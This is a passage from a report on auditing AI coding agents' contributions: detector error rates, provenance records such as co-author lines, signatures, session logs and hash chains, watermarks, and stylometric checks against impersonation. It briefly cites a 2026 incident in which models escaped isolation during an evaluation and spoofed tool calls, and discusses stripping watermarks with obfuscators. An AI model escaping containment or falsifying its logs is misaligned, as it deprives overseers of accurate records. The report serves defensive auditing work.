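| Human-written | 157 | 2,343 | 2,500 |
| Total | 3,885 | 6,115 | 10,000 |

About 96% of the flags are now correct. But agents also made about 62% of the unflagged commits, so an auditor who took a clean result to mean human work would be wrong more often than not.

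The same calculation for other shares gives the probability that an agent made a commit:

| Agent share | If flagged | If not flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 5.9% | 33% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 73% | 15% |
| 50% | 89% | 35% |
| 75% | 96% | 62% |
| 95% | 99% | 91% |

A flag is therefore weak evidence that an agent wrote a commit when agents are rare. Clean results become less reliable as agents become more common, and the reassuring numbers in the table largely reflect how few commits agents were assumed to write. If agents write 1% of commits, an unflagged commit is almost certainly human, but a commit has a 99% chance of being human before anyone tests it.

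Even where agents are rare, clean results can't show that the list of agent-made changes is complete. If agents make 5.9% of commits, each unflagged commit has only a 3.3% chance of being an agent's. But about 9,100 of every 10,000 commits would be unflagged, and agents would have made about 300 of those.

If agents wrote 5.9% of commits, a detector with the same recall would have to flag no more than about one in 600 human commits for 95% of its flags to be correct. If agents wrote 75% of commits, recall would have to be above 98% for a clean result to leave less than a 5% chance of agent authorship, assuming the same false-positive rate.

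The token score of Xu and colleagues detected 79.4% of files that AI had written in full, with a false-positive rate of 1%, so a flag multiplies the odds that a file is fully AI-written by about 79. If 5.9% of a project's files were fully AI-written, about 83% of its flags would be correct. The score detected only 5.7% of files in which AI had just filled gaps. If 5.9% of the project's files were of that type instead, about 26% of its flags would be correct.

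A share of 75% is plausible. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code is AI-generated and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous fall. But this is a share of code, and the share of commits could be higher or lower. If AI-made commits added three times as much code as human ones, AI could write 75% of the code while making only half of the commits. If instead every commit were three-quarters AI-written, all of them would contain AI-written code.

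The formula should use the share of agent-made commits among those under examination, which may differ from the project's average. In a project that is 75% agent-made, a programmer who writes everything by hand still has about one commit in sixteen flagged, all of them wrongly. An auditor who quotes the 96% precision against that programmer assumes that the programmer uses agents as much as everyone else does, which may be the point in dispute.

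### Precision can rise while the evidence gets weaker

Horikawa and colleagues observed how an agent's share of commits affects a detector's precision. They applied their June 2025 detector to later months without updating it. It got no better at ranking the commits, but its precision for Claude Code rose from 0.028 to 0.320 as Claude Code's share of the test commits rose from 0.003 to 0.108.

Converting these figures to odds suggests that a flag became weaker evidence:

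| | Agent share | Precision | Multiplier from a flag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest share | 0.003 | 0.028 | about 9.6 |
| Highest share | 0.108 | 0.320 | about 3.9 |

If a flag had still multiplied the odds by 9.6 when the share reached 0.108, precision would have been about 54% instead of 32%. The published share of 0.003 is rounded, so the first multiplier could be anywhere from about 8 to 11, which is still at least twice the second multiplier. Some of the decline may not be real, because undisclosed agent work probably became more common too, and any that the detector flagged would count as a false alarm.

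An auditor comparing detectors, or the same detector in two projects, should therefore compare the multipliers or the error rates behind them. Precision alone could make a poor detector in a project with many agents look better than a good one in a project with few.

### Many flags on one account

A single flag is weak evidence where agents are rare, so an auditor might look at many commits from one account. Suppose that the best commit detector flags 10 of an account's 20 commits. This is about what one would expect if an agent made all 20, whereas a person would average between one and two flags. If the errors were independent, each flag would multiply the odds by 7.9 and each clean result by 0.54, so the combined multiplier would be

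(0.497 / 0.063)^10 × (0.503 / 0.937)^10 ≈ 2,000,000

The evidence would be about two million times as likely to come from an agent's account as from a person's. Even if the prior probability that the account was an agent's were only 5.9%, the final odds in favour of an agent would be over 100,000 to one.

The errors are not independent, though. The detector relies heavily on the commit message, and a person who writes long, careful messages tends to do so every time. If that habit causes one false alarm, it will probably cause others.

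Suppose that one programmer in 20 writes such long messages that the detector flags their commits as often as an agent's, about half the time. It flags only 4% of everyone else's. (These figures are invented, but they give the same average false-positive rate of about 6.3%.) The chance of exactly 10 flags in 20 commits is then:

| Who made the commits | Chance of exactly 10 flags |
|---|---:|
| An agent | 17.6% |
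| A person who writes long messages | 17.6% |
| Any other person | about 1 in 800 million |
| A randomly chosen person | 0.88% |

The flags rule out nearly everyone who writes short messages, but they can't distinguish an agent from the one person in 20 who writes long ones. An agent's account is therefore 20 times as likely as a person's to get these flags (17.6 to 0.88). Given a starting chance of 5.9%, the flags raise the chance that the account is an agent's to about 56%.

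More commits from the same account wouldn't help. With 100 flags in 200 commits, the calculation that assumes independence gives odds with more than 60 digits, but the correct odds in this example are still about 20 to one.

The same problem affects clean results. If the errors were independent, 20 unflagged commits in a row would favour a person by about 250,000 to one. But suppose that one in ten agent users tell the agent to write short messages, and the detector flags only 4% of their commits. Then 20 clean results favour a person by only about ten to one. In a project with an agent share of 75%, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that the account was an agent's.

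The size of this effect is unknown because Horikawa and colleagues report error rates per commit, not per person. But the detector's poor results on Claude Code commits matched for size suggest that the effect is large. Horikawa and colleagues also resampled whole repositories when calculating confidence intervals, to allow for similarity among commits in the same repository.

An auditor can partly correct for personal habits by running the detector on the account's own commits from before coding agents existed. If it flags 40% of those, a new flag multiplies the odds that an agent was involved by only about 1.2 (0.497 / 0.40). If it flags 4% of the old commits but half of the recent ones, the change could come from an agent, but it could also come from a new job, a project rule about commit messages, or a tool that writes the messages for code the person still types.

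### Estimating a total

Errors that make individual verdicts unreliable matter less for a total, provided the auditor knows how common they are. The fraction of all commits that a detector flags is

flag rate = r s + f (1 − s)

Solving for the agent share gives

s = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the detector flags 2,000 of a project's 10,000 commits. With a recall of 0.497 and a false-positive rate of 0.063, the estimated agent share is (0.20 − 0.063) / (0.497 − 0.063), or about 32%. The auditor can conclude that agents made about 3,200 commits, that the detector caught about 1,600 of them, and that about 400 of the flags are false alarms, but can't tell from this calculation which flags are false.

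Chance variation in this example adds an uncertainty of only about two percentage points either way, if the commits are independent. The error rates are a much bigger source of uncertainty, because they have to be right for this particular project:

| Recall in this project | False-positive rate in this project | Estimated agent share |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 49.7% | 6.3% | 32% |
| 49.7% | 10% | 25% |
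| 30% | 6.3% | 58% |

The standard error rates will overstate the agents' share if the people in this project write longer messages than average, and understate it if those who use agents ask for short ones. An impossible result is a sign that the rates don't fit the project. A flag rate of 4%, for example, would give a share of −5%, probably because the false-positive rate is lower in this project than in the original test.

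The formula fails when recall is close to the false-positive rate. In Horikawa and colleagues' test with Claude Code as an unfamiliar agent, recall was 0.5%, and the published precision and agent share imply a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. The detector therefore flags almost the same fraction of commits whoever made them, so the flag rate gives hardly any information about the agent share.

Both error rates are hard to measure for a particular project. Its old commits may not represent what people write now, and the commits that agents signed may differ from the agent work left unsigned.

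### An estimate for GitHub

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, used this formula to estimate how much Python code on GitHub came from AI. They ran a detector on functions from 2019 to 2024, keeping only functions where a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines. This excluded small edits, which are the hardest to classify.

The version that Daniotti and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* covers about 5 million functions by 160,097 developers in six countries. By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States, 23–24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India. These figures include any substantial use of AI, including chatbots and autocompletion, and mostly predate coding agents.

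The detector is a fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT encoder. The human-written examples were mainly functions from 2018, before capable AI models existed. To make AI counterparts, one language model described each function in English and another wrote a new function from the description. On examples held back from training, the detector had a ROC AUC of 0.96 and an average true-positive rate (recall) of 0.95. The correction also depends on the false-positive rate, which the main text of the *Science* article doesn't give.

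The estimated share of AI-written code could change if the assumed false-positive rate or recall is wrong. With a recall of 95% and an invented false-positive rate of 10%, a flag rate of about 35% corresponds to a share of 29%. If the false-positive rate on human code from 2024 were actually 15%, the same flag rate would mean a share of about 25%. If the false-positive rate were 10% but the recall on real AI code were only 75%, the share would be about 38%.

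Some evidence suggests that the false-positive rate carried over to real code. In the 2025 version, the corrected share for the United States in 2020 was about zero, as it should have been before these tools existed. But this check covers only human code from 2020. If people now write more like AI models, perhaps because they learn from them, the detector would flag more human functions in 2024 than in 2020, and the estimate would be too high.

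The detector's recall is harder to check because the AI examples were unedited model output. If developers revise AI functions until they fit the project, as Mao and colleagues suggest, the detector will miss more of them than it did in testing, and the 29% will be too low.

Daniotti and colleagues also tested the detector on newer models and on code from real conversations with chatbots. It was somewhat less accurate on both, and retraining on the newer models' code improved it. The newer models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, according to the accompanying dataset, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026). Agents in late 2026 run on later models, so anyone repeating the estimate today would need to measure the error rates again.

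The study also needed estimates for individual developers, to test whether those who used more AI produced more code. In the 2025 version, the researchers averaged the detector's results over eight functions at a time. With a recall of 95%, a false-positive rate of 10% and a true AI share of 30%, an estimate from eight independent functions has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so the estimate could easily be 10% or 50%. Averaging over more functions reduces this random error, but not error caused by a developer's personal habits.

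To account for stable habits, the researchers compared each developer's results across quarters. If someone's style always adds ten points to their estimated AI use, those ten points cancel out. The researchers also repeated the analysis on data from before 2022, treating any apparent AI use as a false alarm, and found no statistically significant link between these false alarms and how much a developer produced.

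## What records can verify an agent's contributions, and what can style add to them?

To identify which changes an agent made, an auditor needs a provenance record from the time of each change. An estimate of the total amount of AI-written code doesn't identify individual changes. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that the companies building agents record attribution at commit time, because detection can't recover a signature that someone has removed.

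Provenance records don't depend on style, so a formatter can't erase them, although it can obscure which lines they refer to. The weakest records are lines of text that anyone can type or delete, while falsifying the strongest would require access to a separate system.

### Lines in the commit message

Claude Code adds a co-author line to its commits by default. The line names the model, as in "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5" from VelvetShark's *Claude Code GitHub co author*. Git treats this line as ordinary text and doesn't check it. If the line is accurate, it shows that an agent took part in the commit, but not which code the agent wrote or how much a person changed afterwards.

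Users can easily remove the text that Claude Code and Cursor add to contributions. According to Anthropic's *settings reference*, users can replace the text that Claude Code adds to commits, and an empty setting hides the text it adds to pull requests. They can also turn off the session link that Claude Code adds by default in cloud sessions. Horikawa and colleagues report that users and administrators can turn off the line Cursor adds.

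A tool may also have several attribution settings that conflict. In *Can not disable commit attribution on CLI*, a Cursor user, gemyagouatc, had turned off the attribution line in the editor, but the command-line version kept adding it because it has separate settings. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, shows how to make OpenAI's Codex add a co-author line in automated pipelines and omit it in an "explore" mode. A project's history can therefore contain both attributed and unattributed work by the same agent.

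Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* describes managed settings, which an organisation's administrators deploy and users can't override. A firm could use these to require the co-author line, but a developer could still use Git to remove the line from the commit message before sharing the commit.

A co-author line can also be false. In April 2026, Microsoft changed the default for a setting in its code editor, Visual Studio Code, from "off" to "all". The editor then listed Copilot as co-author of any commit that involved AI, even if Copilot had only completed a line. It's FOSS reports that Microsoft did not mention the change in a release note. Developers complained that Copilot appeared as co-author on commits for which they hadn't used it, according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119. Horikawa and colleagues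 count three consecutive releases in which the default changed.

Anyone tracking Copilot's use through these lines could have mistaken the new default for a surge in use. At least one project found a false line in its history. Developers at 3GPP, the mobile-phone standards body, filed an issue titled *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* to request the line's removal from a specific commit.

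Missing attribution lines are harder to notice. Agent identifiers appeared in 5.0% of the pull requests that AIDev labels as human, and the labels can't show how many others used an agent without leaving an identifier.

### Accounts and signed commits

The author name on a commit is as easy to change as its message. Tietze (2025), in *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*, uses a settings file to make "Claude Code" the author of the agent's commits. Tietze does this to be open about using AI, but someone could use the same method to put Claude Code's name on handwritten code.

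A bot account on GitHub is better evidence, because only someone with access to the account can open a pull request from it. Ghaleb explains that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts. Their labels in AIDev therefore don't depend on what the pull request contains, unlike Claude Code's. A bot account shows which service opened the pull request, but a person may have added commits to it.

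The link between an account and a commit is weaker, because GitHub normally makes it by matching the email address in the commit, which the contributor chooses. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* cites a study in which Holtgrave and colleagues examined 50,328 critical open-source projects and found that attackers could hijack more than 573,000 email addresses and forge past contributions.

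A digital signature makes such forgery much harder. The signer's computer calculates a hash of the commit, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed a single character. It then signs that hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the commit is unchanged and that the signature came from the private key.

Checking a commit's signature doesn't reveal who wrote the code. If a developer's computer signs commits automatically, an agent running on it can produce commits with the developer's valid signature. Anyone who steals the key can do the same. A developer can also paste in an agent's code and sign the commit, and the signature then correctly shows that the developer approved it. Giving the agent its own key helps separate its commits from the developer's, but only if no one else can use that key.

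Signing is also too rare to cover most projects. Holtgrave and colleagues found that only 2% of users sign all their commits.

### Line-level traces

None of these records identifies individual lines. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions Agent Trace, one of several proposed formats for recording what agents did and which lines they affected. A trace can record, for example, that an AI wrote lines 40 to 59 of a file in a particular commit, and link to the conversation that produced them.

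Suppose a trace records that an AI wrote lines 40 to 59 of a file. If someone later inserts ten lines at the top, the AI's lines become 50 to 69. The trace is still usable, because Git's `blame` command finds the commit that last changed each line, and the auditor can look up that commit's trace. But if a formatter then changes one of those lines, `blame` points to the formatting commit, which has no trace of the AI. Git can skip formatting commits if the project keeps a list of them. `blame` also credits a whole line to a person who only renames one variable in it.

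A trace is more detailed than a signed commit, but an unsigned trace is easier to forge. It is usually a data file, so someone with access can edit it unless the tool signs it or stores it elsewhere. Traces also cover only the tools that write them. If a developer copies a function from a chatbot's website, the editor may record it as human work.

### Session logs

A session log records how the agent produced the change. The format that Kainan and Hershman propose includes the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning and replies, and each tool call with its result. If a log contains a successful command to write a function, and the same function appears in the commit, that is strong evidence that the agent wrote it.

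A log needs to record the result of each command as well as the request, or it will include edits the agent never made. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 real agent sessions at work. In 40 of 3,548 cases, the agent requested a change to a file but the change never succeeded.

An auditor also has to link each log to the right commit, and timestamps aren't enough. Khan and Kumar K S looked for work that one session had produced and another had reused. They linked 24 pairs of sessions by comparing file contents, but found only six of those pairs by looking for sessions within ten minutes of each other. The median gap was 8.8 days. Developers may similarly commit an agent's work long after the session ends.

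Kainan and Hershman's design links an agent's session logs to a commit when the developer makes it. A program signs a statement containing the commit's identifier and a hash of each session log that contributed to the commit. If someone edits a log, it no longer matches its hash. However, Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that the signature doesn't show that the statement is true or complete, and doesn't prevent anyone from deleting it. Their design therefore includes a check before release that blocks code with no valid statement. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a company that sells software for managing releases, and they report no results from the design's use.

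They recommend keeping the logs where the agent can't change them. They cite a review of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation. The reviewers found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined.

Logs are also sensitive. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records, across 16 of the 45 sessions. A company may therefore be willing to show its logs to an auditor but not to publish them, and an open-source project may have to judge outside contributions without seeing the logs.

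### Hash-chained logs

A hash chain makes it possible to detect later changes to a log. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash of the one before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) followed by e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, h_i is its hash, and H is the function that calculates hashes. Here is a short log with invented hashes, which would really be much longer:

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Hash |
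|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent edits `login.py` | 0000 | 7c3a |
| 2 | Tests fail | 7c3a | b19e |
| 3 | Agent commits the file | b19e | 42d0 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "Tests pass". Its hash is now, say, 5f81, but entry 3 still refers to the old hash, b19e, so the change is obvious. The forger could update entry 3 to match, but that would change entry 3's hash from 42d0. In a longer log, the forger would have to recalculate every later hash.

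Someone who controls the whole log can do this easily, so the auditor needs a copy of the latest hash in a place the forger can't reach. If that copy is 42d0 and the log now ends in a different hash, someone has changed the log. The copy also reveals deletions from the end of the log, which leave a shorter but valid chain.

Khan and Kumar K S built a log of this kind. It took up 20% as much space as the original session logs, and their program could check about 126,000 entries per second, so storage and speed are no great obstacle. The log leaves out prompts, code and command output, and it contained no credential-like strings. But their program relies on the logs that coding tools already produce. If an agent falsified an entry before the program read it, the chain would preserve the false version. The chain would also omit any work that the tool never logged.

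Git uses hashes in this way. A commit's identifier is a hash of its contents, message, author details and the identifiers of the commits before it. If the 3GPP developers removed the false Copilot line by rewriting the original message, the identifiers of that commit and every later one would change. Anyone with an older copy of the repository could see that someone had rewritten the history.

The next table shows how each record fares when the code or its history changes.

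| Record | Reformatting | Squashing commits | Later edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-author line | Stays on the original commit | Survives if the new message includes it | Stays, but doesn't cover the edits |
| Bot account | Stays on the original commit | May survive only on the pull request | Stays, but doesn't cover the edits |
| Signed commit | Original stays valid | Doesn't cover the new commit | Original stays valid |
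| Line-level trace | May lose track of lines | Needs recalculating | Needs a rule for edited lines |
| Session log | Unaffected | Needs a link to the new commit | Covers only its own session |
| Hash-chained log | Unaffected | Needs a link to the new commit | Covers only the sessions it records |

Squashing causes more trouble than reformatting because it replaces the commits that the records refer to. A project that wants to keep squashing could save the original commits or create a new statement for the combined commit when it accepts the work.

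### Project rules and their enforcement

Developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, voted in August 2026 to encourage contributors to disclose AI assistance but not to require it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*). People who submit AI-written code remain responsible for its quality and licensing, and they should discuss large automated submissions with the project first. Debian added no new check, so enforcement still depends on human review. Because disclosure is optional, the lack of a disclosure is not evidence that a person wrote the code.

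The Linux kernel project tells contributors, in its documentation, to credit AI tools in a line beginning "Assisted-by" that gives the agent's name and the model version. Agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies the right to submit the code. Maintainers can see at once when a patch lacks the required "Signed-off-by" line, but they can't tell whether an "Assisted-by" line was wrongly left out, because a patch written without AI tools wouldn't have one either.

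Outright bans also depend on contributors' honesty or reviewers' suspicions. Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with bans in November 2026. The image-processing library libvips rejects code if AI wrote any of it, while pdfcpu, a tool for PDF files, rejects work "created substantially by AI tools". The stb libraries also reject code that an AI has only reviewed. No code detector could enforce that rule, because a review may leave the code unchanged.

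The rules in the catalogue don't specify a test for AI authorship. The Fyrox game engine project rejects pull requests on suspicion of it. The recursion-context project, which maintains a PHP library, threatens to ban people who submit largely AI-generated pull requests.

Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) at Idaho National Laboratory propose a much stricter system for scientific software in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*. Every commit must describe how much AI was involved and in what way, and the repository stores a readable log of the AI sessions. Automated checks look for missing information before a commit goes through, the project rejects contributions without adequate records, and an independent person must review the code. The researchers demonstrated the system on two test cases for a fusion-energy program.

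The checks can show that a form is complete but not that it is true, so a contributor who used an agent could pass them while declaring no AI involvement. The system is therefore better suited to a laboratory, which can inspect its employees' machines and discipline anyone who makes a false declaration, than to a project that accepts code from strangers.

Few projects have a project-wide system that sets out what evidence contributors must provide and how maintainers will check it. Gao and colleagues found no such system in the 50 GitHub repositories they examined, though they did find some rules about AI.

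### Watermarks in the code

A watermark puts the evidence into the code itself, so deleting the co-author line doesn't remove it. The company running the model has to add the watermark. In a common method, a secret key and the preceding token determine which possible next tokens are "green" and which are "red", and the model slightly favours the green ones. Someone with the key can later repeat the division and count the green tokens.

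Let T be the number of tokens, G the number of green ones, and γ the fraction expected by chance. The test calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

A high z means that the code has more green tokens than chance would explain. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, ordinary code would have about 100 green tokens. If 130 are green, z is 4.2, and ordinary code would score that high or higher only about once in 90,000 tests.

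This works less well on predictable code, such as the `range` after `for i in`, because the model will usually write the same token whatever its colour. Suppose 150 of the 200 tokens are this predictable, so only half of them are green, and the model makes 80% of the other 50 green. The total is 75 + 40 = 115, and z falls to 2.1. About one unmarked sample in 60 would score that high. A stronger bias would raise z, but it could make the model write code that doesn't work.

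Some methods therefore mark and count only the tokens the model was uncertain about. In this example, 40 of those 50 tokens are green, which brings z back to 4.2. But to identify those tokens, the tester has to run a language model on the code, ideally with the original prompt.

Renaming a variable can remove part of the watermark, because it replaces the name and also changes the colour of the next token, which depends on the token before it. Changing spaces and line breaks can have the same effect, since these are tokens too. In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2025) tested three watermarking methods on code that had been through obfuscators, which rename variables and rewrite code to make it hard to read. The detectors did about as well as guessing, with ROC AUCs close to 0.5. A person determined to remove a watermark could therefore do so with existing tools. This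 doesn't show that ordinary formatting would remove one, because an obfuscator changes far more than Black does.

### Comparing a commit with the account's own history

Style can help an auditor check records that may be wrong. The most relevant test is in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*. An attacker who commits from a stolen account may have a valid signature and password, so the researchers test whether the commit resembles the account's earlier work.

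The researchers trained a version of the encoder UniXcoder on the history of the Linux kernel. They split 398,505 commits by 4,474 people into training and test sets, with nobody appearing in both. They first removed email addresses and sign-off lines, which could have revealed the author's name. The encoder learns to give similar embeddings to commits by the same person, based on the message and the changed lines.

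The encoder distinguished same-author pairs of commits from different-author pairs with a ROC AUC of 0.932, using commits by people who were not in its training data. The message alone gave 0.931 and the code alone 0.907. Code worked much better here than in the tests for detecting agents, perhaps because kernel developers have more distinctive habits or keep working on similar parts of the system. The researchers tried to reduce the effect of subject matter by training on commits from the same part of the kernel, but they acknowledge this control is imperfect.

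To check a new commit, the detector measures its distance from each of the account's previous 20 commits and takes the average:

score = (1/20) × Σ (1 − similarity to earlier commit)

If a developer's commits usually have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, their scores are around 0.2. A forged commit with an average similarity of 0.3 to them would score 0.7 and stand out.

The detector scores the message for changes of fewer than 1,000 characters, because they contain little code to compare. It scores the code for changes of 6,000 characters or more, and averages the two scores for changes in between. For accounts with a long history, it also converts the score into a percentile of the account's earlier scores, so that people with varied habits don't dominate the list.

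The researchers first simulated impersonation by putting the wrong author's name on a tenth of the kernel commits. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 77.2% of these using commit messages and 62.7% using code. They then ran a test closer to a real attack, hiding one short commit by someone else in each of several leading maintainers' histories. In a list of about 60,600 commits, the typical planted commit had 50 genuine ones ranked above it, and the worst had 1,843.

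### Two real attacks

In March 2021, attackers added two malicious commits to the source code of the PHP programming language under the names of two of its maintainers, disguising them as typo fixes. The researchers used the detector, without retraining it, to rank 26,680 commits by PHP's maintainers. A reviewer reading from the top would have found the first forgery after 248 genuine commits and the second after 274.

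Both forgeries ranked in about the top 1% of commits, which is impressive for a detector trained on another project. But a reviewer would have had to read 276 commits to find them both, a precision of 0.7%, and two forgeries are too few to show how often the method would work. The code alone was nearly useless, with 11,700 genuine commits ranked above the first forgery.

The other attack, ForceMemo, affected hundreds of Python repositories in 2026. The attackers used stolen credentials to replace existing commits with malicious versions, keeping the victims' names and the original dates. The researchers studied 40 of the repositories, which contained 62 forged commits. They could score only 28, mostly because the other accounts had too little history, even when the comparison used five earlier commits instead of 20.

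Typically, only one genuine commit ranked above the forgery. All 28 forgeries were large, so the detector relied on the code. In 24 of the repositories, the reviewer would have needed to read at most 13.3% of the list. In the other four, the share ranged from 30.8% to 42.0%, and in the worst case 126 genuine commits ranked above the forgery.

Those four accounts had no stable baseline. Their histories contained bulk uploads of data or large repetitive edits. If an account's genuine commits score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, a forgery scoring 0.7 isn't unusual. In these repositories, the forgery scored between the 38th and 63rd percentiles of the account's history.

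These results are for attackers who made no known attempt to copy their victims' style, and the researchers did not test deliberate imitation. Commit messages would be the easiest to imitate, since anyone can read a maintainer's past messages and ask a language model to write another in the same style. Code may be harder to imitate because it also has to work. An attacker could also make a change longer or shorter to choose which score the detector uses, or introduce a new style gradually so that each commit resembles the last few.

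A developer who starts using an agent could cause the same gradual change without meaning to. The first agent-written commits might stand out, but after 20 of them the detector would compare new commits only with the agent's work. A handwritten commit might then get a higher score than an agent's. The researchers neither identified nor removed AI-assisted commits, so the effect on their results is unknown. An auditor looking for agents would do better to keep a fixed baseline from before the account's owner started using agents.

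### When style and record disagree

The researchers recommend using the scores to order commits for human review rather than to block them automatically. In the PHP case, a threshold low enough to catch both forgeries would also have blocked 274 genuine commits.

If a commit from a person's account looks unlike their earlier work and has no agent signature, the auditor can first ask them whether they made it. If they didn't, someone may have broken into the account, and the project should suspend the account's access and check its other recent commits. If they did, a session log could show whether they used an agent, as long as the firm keeps logs for all the tools its developers use. If there is no log, the unusual style is a reason to review the code more carefully, but not to relabel the commit as an agent's.

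A commit can also credit an agent but look like the developer's usual work. The agent may have matched the style of the surrounding code, or the co-author line may be false, as in the Visual Studio Code case. The auditor can check which version of the tool the developer was using and whether the session log contains the edit. The label should stay until one of these checks shows it is wrong, since an agent that follows instructions well would also write code that looks like the developer's.

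An auditor can't use style to check a new account, which has no earlier work for comparison, or an account whose commits vary too much in style. The auditor can identify these accounts in advance from their histories and send their commits straight to other checks. For attacks like ForceMemo, the researchers suggest scanning the code for large encoded blocks of data. This scan would work regardless of who or what wrote the commit.
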